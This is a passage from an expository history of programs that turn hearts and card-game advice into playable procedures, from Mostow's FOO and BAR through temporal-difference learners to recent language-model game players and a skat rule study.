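```

The obstacle is now `cards-in-hand`. The player can work out which cards are unseen, and these include all of an opponent's cards, so if no unseen card belongs to the suit, no opponent can have one. The planner can therefore replace `(cards-in-hand p)` with `(unseen-cards)` and get a narrower condition that still guarantees a void.

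Now nothing in the condition depends on `p`, so "some opponent" drops out, and the two uses of `not` cancel:

```
(achieve (exists c (unseen-cards)
           (in-suit c (suit-of (card-of me)))))
```

In words, the plan is to lead a suit that has at least one card still unseen. The player can check this condition and chooses which card to lead, so every part of the plan passes the test and the planner can stop.

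The result is the counting test from the thesis, which gives no warning until every opponent is void. The trace shows one way this weakness can arise. The planner treated `void` as the obstacle and replaced it without taking the surrounding expression into account, so "some opponent" no longer had any effect. The planner would have to rewrite `exists p` and `void` together to find the better test, which warns as soon as the suit has fewer unseen cards than there are opponents. Concentrating on the smallest failing part greatly reduces the search, but it can make the planner miss that kind of solution.

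### What a thousandfold reduction is worth

Mostow reported that BAR reduced the number of alternatives by a factor of 10³ compared with an earlier operationalizer, evidently FOO. The figure is best read as an order of magnitude because it is given as a single power of ten. It doesn't establish how many alternatives remained or on how many problems the reduction held, and its importance depends heavily on what counts as an alternative.

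If there are ten options at each step, three steps allow 1,000 sequences, so a thousandfold reduction is equivalent to removing three choices. A derivation of 100 steps would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences before the reduction and 10⁹⁷ after it. Spread evenly over the derivation, the reduction would lower the number of options at each step from ten to about 9.3, a difference a person would hardly notice.

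The same thousandfold reduction matters much more when there are only a few steps. Four steps with ten options each give 10,000 sequences, and dividing by 1,000 leaves ten, few enough for someone to read and choose from. This fits better with how people used BAR, since they selected among plans.

The number also depends on whether different orders of the same steps count as different alternatives. Seven independent steps have 5,040 possible orders. A planner that treated all of them as one plan would cut the count for those steps more than a thousandfold without getting any better at telling useful steps from useless ones.

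Mostow stated in the same summary that BAR still needed a user to choose among alternative plans. People had also made decisions earlier, when they encoded the advice, defined its terms and marked the hearts concepts.

The choice BAR left to the user was in some ways harder than the ones it removed. In the reconstruction above, all four outlines lead to executable procedures, but the first procedure forbids every lead and the last almost never forbids anything. A user has to foresee this from the outline or carry the plan through and look at the result. A strong hearts player could easily judge the finished procedures, but would need to understand program transformations to compare the plans.

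### Examples and measurements as guides

Ellman suggested that an example could replace part of the user's work. The program would receive a card that avoids taking points, and would accept only translations of the advice that allow that card. In Ellman's example, the teacher plays the seven of hearts on an eight while also holding the four and the two. A program could reject "always play your lowest card", which would produce the two. "Play below the highest card so far" allows all three cards, and the search procedure would propose the same three, so the example leaves more than one possible endpoint.

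Explanation-based learning makes more use of the example. The program works out why the seven was a good play and keeps only the facts that the explanation needed. The example settles many of the choices that FOO's user had to make. The trick already contains a heart, so the program doesn't have to ask whether points are possible, and the eight beats the seven, so it doesn't have to approximate "certain to lose" by "low". Ellman's student learns the rule that whenever the trick contains hearts, one should play the highest legal card that is guaranteed to lose.

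The teacher has supplied only one move, whereas FOO's user might have made 100 choices. But the rule applies only in situations where the same explanation holds, so it doesn't cover a player who must lead or one whose every card might win.

Richard Keller's MetaLEX, which followed the LEXCOP design, addressed the lack of a measure of progress. FOO, BAR and LEXCOP treated an expression as either operational or not, whereas Keller treated operationality as a matter of degree. According to Ellman, Keller proposed recording how much processor time each part of a concept description took, so that the program could work next on the slowest part. The program would also test how often an approximation wrongly included or excluded cases.

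Dietterich and Bennett praised a table in Keller's 1987 dissertation that related two of MetaLEX's operators to changes in efficiency, accuracy and the range of problems it could solve. The table is similar to a table of differences, but it concerns how good the result is. They also reported that MetaLEX changed its problem solver so that it handled most problems very efficiently but could no longer solve some others, which counted as an improvement under the utility functions Keller considered.

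BAR could have borrowed only part of this, because a program can time an expression only if the expression runs. Dietterich and Bennett pointed out that explanation-based learning starts with a goal that the program can already achieve, given enough time, and then finds a faster way to achieve it. The warning about voids starts with a fact that the player can't obtain by computing for longer. Timing could help to compare the four finished procedures, but not to find the steps that lead from `void` to any of them.

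### Replaying earlier choices

A person who guides a derivation leaves a record of useful choices. Mostow (1989), in *Design by derivational analogy*, examined four systems that reused such records to help design programs, circuits and other complex artefacts. The systems solved a new problem by replaying the plan for an old one and modifying it where necessary. He compared them partly by how far they could work without the user.

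FOO's derivation for "avoid taking points" would transfer easily to some other advice. For the hypothetical `(avoid (take-queen me) (trick))`, about the queen of spades, a program could follow nearly the same steps with almost no help from a person. It would unfold `avoid` and `trick`, split the trick into the same two parts and discard the same one. It would then unfold `take-queen` instead of `take-points`. Partial matching would give "do not win a trick that has the queen", and the same two approximations would turn this into "play a low card in the suit led if the trick could contain the queen".

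The steps fit "Get the Lead" less well. Its goal is to win the trick, so the opening steps about avoiding an event don't apply. The later steps, which connect the winner with the rank of the player's card, are useful but need reversing, because a program that copied them literally would recommend a low card to a player who wants to win.

To make the right change, the program needs the reason for the original step, which was that a low card is more likely to lose. A list of rules and the places where FOO applied them doesn't include that reason, which the user knew and had no need to write down. BAR's plans would be a better starting point, since means-ends analysis chooses each step for a purpose that the program can record. STRIPS kept a related record for its robot plans, a table of which actions supplied the conditions for later ones. According to Ellman, this helped it determine when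 part of an old plan would be useful in a new problem.

Mostow's comparison covered seven issues, including how a system finds a suitable old plan, matches the parts of the old design to the new one and decides which steps still apply. A person would otherwise have to make these decisions. *Automated reuse of design plans* cites a 1986 paper by Mostow called *Why are design derivations hard to replay?* and a later one on replaying derivations of search algorithms in a program named DIOGENES.

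When replay works, it can eliminate far more choices than BAR's planner. If 90 steps of a 100-step derivation carry over unchanged, the person has only ten choices left to make. With ten options per step, this reduces the number of possible derivations by a factor of 10⁹⁰. But someone has to guide the whole first derivation of each kind, and Mostow's thesis dealt with only eleven pieces of advice.

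## Judging the rewritten advice by playing hearts

FOO could turn "flush the queen" into an instruction to lead spades, but it could not test whether following the instruction helped players take fewer points. In 2000, almost twenty years after Mostow's thesis, Fürnkranz and colleagues knew of no program that had used FOO's output to play hearts. They built several such programs and ran three tournaments of 100,000 games each under the thesis's three-player rules, including those for the jack of diamonds and shooting the moon.

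They programmed the rules of hearts by hand and took the eleven pieces of operational advice from the thesis. The thesis didn't specify how much each piece should count in a given position, so they used machine learning to determine that.

### Nine proposals and seventeen facts

Six of the eleven pieces of advice propose cards to play. One of the six, "Get Void", doesn't specify which suit to get rid of, so Fürnkranz and colleagues split it into four, one for each suit. That made nine sources of proposals:

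| Advice | Cards it proposes | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid Taking Points (search) | Cards certain to take no points in this trick | 1 |
| Avoid Taking Points (low card) | Cards below the highest so far, if the trick has points | 1 |
| Get the Lead | Cards that take the trick | 1 |
| Flush the Queen | Any spade, when leading with the queen still out | 1 |
| Safely Flush the Queen | Spades below the queen, in the same situation | 1 |
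| Get Void | All legal cards of one suit, when leading or unable to follow | 4 |

The other five pieces became 17 facts about the state of the game. One is whether the queen of spades has been played or is in the player's own hand, and four are counts of the cards already played in each suit. The remaining twelve are inferences, from past play and from counting, about whether a player is void in a suit.

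### Playing by vote

For comparison, Fürnkranz and colleagues wrote two players that didn't learn. The random player chose each legal card with equal probability. The voting player gave a card one vote for each source that proposed it, played the card with the most votes and broke ties at random. It ignored the 17 facts, because a fact such as "the queen has gone" isn't a recommendation to play a particular card.

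Suppose West leads the nine of hearts, East plays the five, and South, playing last, can play the queen, seven or three. The seven and the three each get two votes, one from each version of "avoid taking points", and the queen gets one vote from "Get the Lead". The player therefore picks the seven or the three at random.

That result is sensible, but "avoid taking points" has two votes only because the thesis happened to derive two procedures from it. If there had been only one, all three cards would have tied, and South would have played the queen a third of the time. The number of procedures derived from a piece of advice is unrelated to the advice's importance.

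In other positions, overlapping proposals are useful. "Flush the Queen" proposes every card that "Safely Flush the Queen" does. When the player leads while the queen is still out, this pair therefore gives a low spade two votes and the king of spades one, which ranks them correctly. The four versions of "Get Void" don't affect the choice of a lead, because together they give every legal card exactly one vote.

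### Learning how much each piece should count

The learning players replaced the equal votes with weights that depended on the facts. For each card, they added up the weights of the sources that proposed it, then played the card with the highest total. If "Get the Lead" had a weight of 0.9 in South's position and each version of "avoid taking points" had 0.3, South would play the queen, because its total would be 0.9 against 0.6 for the other card.

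Each weight was meant to estimate how well the game would turn out if the player followed that advice now, from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. After each trick, the program took each source that had proposed the card it played and moved its weight a tenth of the way towards the same source's weight in the next position. For example, a weight of 0.60 followed by one of 0.70 would become 0.61. After the last trick, the program used the actual result of the game instead of the next weight. Over many games, this method, called temporal-difference learning, spread information about results back to the early tricks.

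Fürnkranz and colleagues tried two ways of storing the weights. The first was a table with a row for every combination of facts. To keep it small, they left out the four card counts and merged the twelve facts about voids into eight. With the fact about the queen, that left nine yes-or-no facts, which have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Each combination needed a weight for each of the nine sources, which made 4,608 weights to estimate. Each card count can take 14 values, so including all four would have multiplied the number of rows by up to 14⁴ = 38,416.

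The second was a small neural network, with 17 inputs for the facts, 13 units in a middle layer, nine outputs for the weights and 338 connections between units. It used all the facts, including the counts. Unlike the table, it could apply what it learned in one position to similar ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues used existing software with its default settings.

The table learner began with equal weights, so at first it played exactly like the voting player. When it trained against two random players, it got worse over the first thousand games, then improved steadily and played best after about 10,000. The network learned more slowly but ended up slightly better. In some runs it later got a little worse, which Fürnkranz and colleagues couldn't explain.

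### What the advice contributed and what learning added

For the tournaments, three copies of the network started with different random weights and trained by playing against each other. Each then played 100,000 games, with its weights fixed, against one voting player and one random player. The scores are average points per game, and lower is better:

| Learner | Learned weights | Voting | Random | Voting ahead of random by | Learner ahead of voting by |
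|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.86 | 4.17 | 6.90 | 2.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 4.36 | 7.22 | 2.86 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 3.59 | 4.26 | 6.97 | 2.71 | 0.67 |

Most of the benefit came from the advice itself. The voting player took about 2.8 fewer points per game than the random player, and the learners averaged another 0.6 fewer. Simply counting votes therefore achieved about four-fifths of the learners' improvement over random play. FOO's approximations could have made the advice useless or harmful, but these scores are good evidence that they didn't.

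The gap between the learners and the voting player probably exaggerates what learning achieved. All three players sat at the same table, so points the learner avoided often went to somebody else. The second learner had the best score of the three, and both its opponents had their worst. The scores in each tournament add up to about 15, so if a second voting player had taken the learner's seat and the random player had still taken about seven points, the two voting players would have taken about four each. The learners averaged 3.6, so by this rough estimate learning lowered a player's score by about a third of a point.

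The learners also had more information than the voting player, because they used all eleven pieces of advice and it used only the six that propose cards. Some of the learners' advantage may have come from knowing about voids and the queen, and some from better weights that would have helped in any position. Testing a learner with one fixed weight for each source would have separated these effects, but Fürnkranz and colleagues reported no such player.

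The result also depended on the training run. The first and second learners had the same design and the same kind of training, yet one beat the voting player by three times as much as the other. Each tournament had 100,000 games, so the luck of the deal is unlikely to explain the difference.

### What the weights could not fix

The weights could settle a conflict between two pieces of advice only if the facts distinguished the positions where each should win, and they did not do so for the jack of diamonds. Suppose West leads the jack, East has no diamonds and throws the three of hearts, and South plays last, holding the king and four of diamonds. Taking the trick adds one point to South's score for the heart but subtracts ten for the jack. If "points" in the advice means only the hearts and the queen of spades, both versions of "avoid taking points" propose the four, and the voting player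 lets West take the jack.

A learner could play the king here if "Get the Lead" had a high enough weight. But none of the 17 facts refers to the jack. If West had led the ten of diamonds instead, the facts and the weights would have been the same, and the learner would have taken a heart without winning the jack. More training would not have helped it tell the two tricks apart.

Shooting the moon raises the same difficulty. The facts did not include who had taken the points so far, so a game in which one opponent had taken them all could look the same as one in which the players had shared them. Fürnkranz and colleagues counted both the jack and the moon in the scores, so the learners could lose points in ways that their advice did not address. The facts also did not describe the player's own hand, apart from what the program needed to work out the queen and the voids. Different training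 methods led to almost the same best performance, which Fürnkranz and colleagues took as evidence that the advice allowed only limited improvement.

The learners' training also did not match how they played. Training estimated each weight separately, as the expected result of following one piece of advice, but the player added the weights together. If a weight really is such an estimate, the player should follow only the advice with the highest weight. Fürnkranz and colleagues tried this and found that it led to worse play than adding the weights. They suspected that the weights could not be treated as independent. For instance, "Get the Lead" may get a good estimate from games where other advice favoured the same card, and then be a poor guide on its own. They left the problem for later work.

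The opponents were weak as well. One played at random, and the other used much of the same advice as the learner, with the same gaps. The experiment included no human players and no other hearts programs. Some of the learned skill may have been specific to these opponents. When a learner played two identical voting players, the one who sat after it did substantially worse than the one who sat before it, apparently because the learner had found ways to exploit mistakes that depended on the seating. In the tournaments, the opponents swapped seats halfway through to even this out. Fürnkranz and colleagues said they had not tried to build a strong player.

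### Advice for a player already at work

Jones objected to FOO's literal reading of advice. Jones also objected that FOO had no existing player to help, and made a similar criticism of TEIRESIAS, a system that collected knowledge from experts for unspecified future use.

Some programs of the time accepted advice in the middle of a problem. Jones thought they made this too easy by assuming that the adviser would respond as soon as a difficulty arose and would explain exactly how to use the advice. Soar, for example, took advice on which operation to choose, but the user had to know what its operations were. A hearts coach can't be expected to know how a program stores its weights. Jones's program Brainstormer avoided both assumptions by recording its open questions.

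The experiment in 2000 answers part of this. The random player knew the rules and could finish a game without any advice, and adding FOO's procedures made it play much better. Learning also linked each piece of advice to the positions where it was useful, which FOO had not done. But the players received all their advice before the first game and could not request more.

Someone who watched a trained learner give away the jack of diamonds might suggest "take any trick that has the jack in it", which would make a good tenth source. It would apply only when the jack is in the current trick, so it includes the condition that the 17 facts lack. The table would need 512 new estimates, and the new advice would need more weight than both versions of "avoid taking points" combined. The old weights might then need further training, because "Get the Lead" would no longer be the only source in favour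 of winning such a trick. This looks feasible, but Fürnkranz and colleagues didn't try it.

Even then, the coach would have had to notice the problem. When two cards had equal totals, the learner chose between them at random. A program closer to Jones's proposal could have recorded such ties as questions. It would still have missed the case of the jack, because the totals there need not be close.

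Fürnkranz and colleagues described two other systems that went further in some respects. Maclin and Shavlik's 1996 system let an observer advise a program that was also learning from rewards, and added the advice to the program's neural network as extra units. It did not deal with conflicting advice. Gordon and Subramanian's 1994 system turned high-level advice into rules, then revised both the rules and their strengths according to how well they worked. The hearts learners could give a bad procedure less weight, but they could not repair it if, for example, "play low" was wrong about a particular lead.

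### A stronger hearts player

In *Learning To Play Hearts*, Sturtevant and White also used temporal-difference learning, but without FOO's advice. They tested their player against a much better opponent, a search program that had clearly beaten one of the best commercial hearts programs of its time but was still weaker than people. With four players and 26 points in each hand, equal players would average 6.5 points each. The learned player beat the search program by about one point per hand.

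Sturtevant and White considered the improvement that Fürnkranz and colleagues had obtained over using the advice without learning to be minor. The tournament scores support that judgement, but the two projects' points are not comparable. Sturtevant and White left out the jack of diamonds and shooting the moon, and their player learned a version of the game with everyone's cards visible. To use it in ordinary hearts, a program would have to generate many possible deals and apply the player to each.

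Their player also started with a sort of advice, 60 simple features that people had chosen for predicting who would take the queen of spades, such as "we have the lead" and "the player with the queen has no other spades". The learner could not beat the search program with these features, even when it could use every pair of them. It could with combinations of three, but there were 34,280 of those. For the complete game, Sturtevant and White kept the 10,000 most useful features for the queen and 2,000 for the hearts.

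The feature that best predicted avoiding the queen combined three simple ones: the player has the lead, the player has exactly one spade below the queen, and the queen's holder has no other spades. Leading that spade forces the holder to play the queen, and someone other than the leader takes it. This is "Safely Flush the Queen" plus the condition that guarantees it works at once. FOO's version omits this condition because a player normally can't see whether it holds. Sturtevant and White's learner could use it in training because all the cards were visible.

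### Language models as translators

Since 2025, researchers have given language models several of the jobs that FOO and its user once shared. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a written description of a game's rules, instead of advice, along with five sample games. The model wrote a Python program that listed the legal moves, worked out their effects and recognised the end of the game. For games with hidden cards, it also wrote a function that proposed a history consistent with what the player had seen. A standard search method then used this code to run 1,000 simulations before each move.

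Gemini did the encoding that a person had done for FOO, including the equivalent of defining `trick` and `take-points`. It did not have to operationalize "avoid taking points", because the search looked directly for a good final result and could test a card by simulating the rest of the game. The search sampled possibilities for the hidden cards, whereas FOO had needed a substitute that the player could observe. Faster computers and a general search method have made much of the rewriting unnecessary when the goal is only to do well in a game with known rules.

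To check the code, Lehrach and colleagues turned the sample games into automatic tests and sent failures back to Gemini until the code passed every test or the budget ran out. They then had the finished players compete in series of 100 matches. In nine of ten games, the players did at least as well as Gemini choosing its own moves.

Gin rummy, a card game with complicated scoring, was the exception to the good test results. After 500 calls to Gemini, the code predicted only 75% or 79% of new moves correctly (the paper gives both figures), and the function for hidden cards passed only about half its tests. The player using this code still beat Gemini. Lehrach and colleagues attributed this to Gemini's very weak play and pointed to how often it forfeited. As with the random hearts player, beating a weak opponent was poor evidence that the program represented the game correctly.

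Passing every test doesn't guarantee good play either. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied a small board game with a tiebreak rule that decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A model without this rule could score perfectly on a test of sampled random games, and it was right about more than 98% of the positions its search visited. Over 4,800 games, a player using such a model scored 40.4% against a player with the full rules, compared with 49.5% when both had the full rules.

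If a rule matters in a fraction r of random games, the chance that it matters in none of N independent games is (1 − r)ᴺ. For r = 2.5%, that chance is 88% for five games and still 8% for 100. In hearts, shooting the moon would be an obvious rule to miss this way, because random players seldom take every point card. Aguilar Martín also found that the language models did not recover the missing rule even from examples chosen to show it. Like FOO, they translated the rules they were given and did not supply what the description had left out.

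*Cardiverse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the voting player. A language model read the description of a card game and proposed twelve strategies in English, then wrote a Python function for each one that scored the possible moves. Li and colleagues added a reversed copy of every function, in case the opposite strategy worked better. They had each function play alone for 400 games, then built up a group of functions according to the group's win rate. The player averaged the scores from this group and chose the highest-scoring move. They reported that the resulting players performed about as well as earlier agents that consulted a language model at every move.

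This system covered nearly the whole of the 1979 plan for taking advice, and a language model also took the adviser's place. The system did not separately check that a function carried out the strategy the model had based it on. It discarded functions that crashed and kept those that helped to win. It would therefore keep a function that departed from its strategy but won games, and drop one that faithfully carried out bad advice. Playing strength is a reasonable test for someone who wants a good player, but an adviser who wants to know whether the program has understood the advice needs a different test.

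### Expert advice for a strong player

Edelkamp (2026), in *Inner-Learning*, tested advice on a skat program that was already good. In skat, three players use 32 cards, and one of them, the declarer, plays against the other two. Edelkamp first extracted 122 rules about hidden cards from an existing skat program and rewrote them in a simple formal language. A typical rule identified cards that a player could not hold, given what that player had just done. A code generator then turned the rules back into a working part of the program.

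Edelkamp then added advice from a document on skat strategy written for people. A language model helped to translate it into eleven more rules, and a person checked each one. To see the rules at work, Edelkamp also built a tool that replayed games and showed which rules had applied in each trick. Six further rules limited how many cards of a certain kind a player could have, such as "at most one of the two black jacks", which the original language could not express. The program then played 83,844 games with each version:

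| Version | Win rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 84.65% | |
| 122 extracted rules | 85.09% | +0.44 |
| With eleven rules from the strategy document | 85.13% | +0.04 |
| With six rules about numbers of cards | 85.84% | +0.71 |

The margin of error for each change was about 0.34 percentage points, so the eleven rules had no measurable effect. In hearts, by contrast, advice lowered the score of a player that had none by almost three points per game. But the skat program already made many inferences about hidden cards and won most of its games, which left little for the advice to improve. The value of advice depends on the player that receives it, and the hearts experiment measured that value only for players with no other knowledge of strategy. The skat test is nearer to what Jones wanted because it added advice to an existing player, though the program still did not influence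 what advice it received.

The language model mainly translated the advice from English, which a person had to do before FOO could start. The strategy document was already partly operationalized, because its principles connected hidden cards with plays that everyone could see. Translation was not enough where the advice did not fit the formal language, and Edelkamp postponed two principles about the distribution of the cards.

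One of the translated rules is that a defender who discards a ten on a trick they cannot win does not have the ace of that suit, because they would have thrown the more valuable ace first. The formal version tests whether the discarded card is a ten outside the trump suit. As printed, it doesn't test whether the player is a defender, so that check must either be in another part of the program or be missing.

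The rule also has a confidence of 100%, although only habit supports it. The program gives the same confidence to the rule that a player who fails to follow suit has none of that suit, which the rules of the game guarantee. Edelkamp argued that the extra rules did no harm because they can only narrow down the possible deals, but a false rule also narrows them down. If a defender keeps the ace and throws the ten to mislead the declarer, the program will exclude the real deal from its calculations for the rest of the hand.
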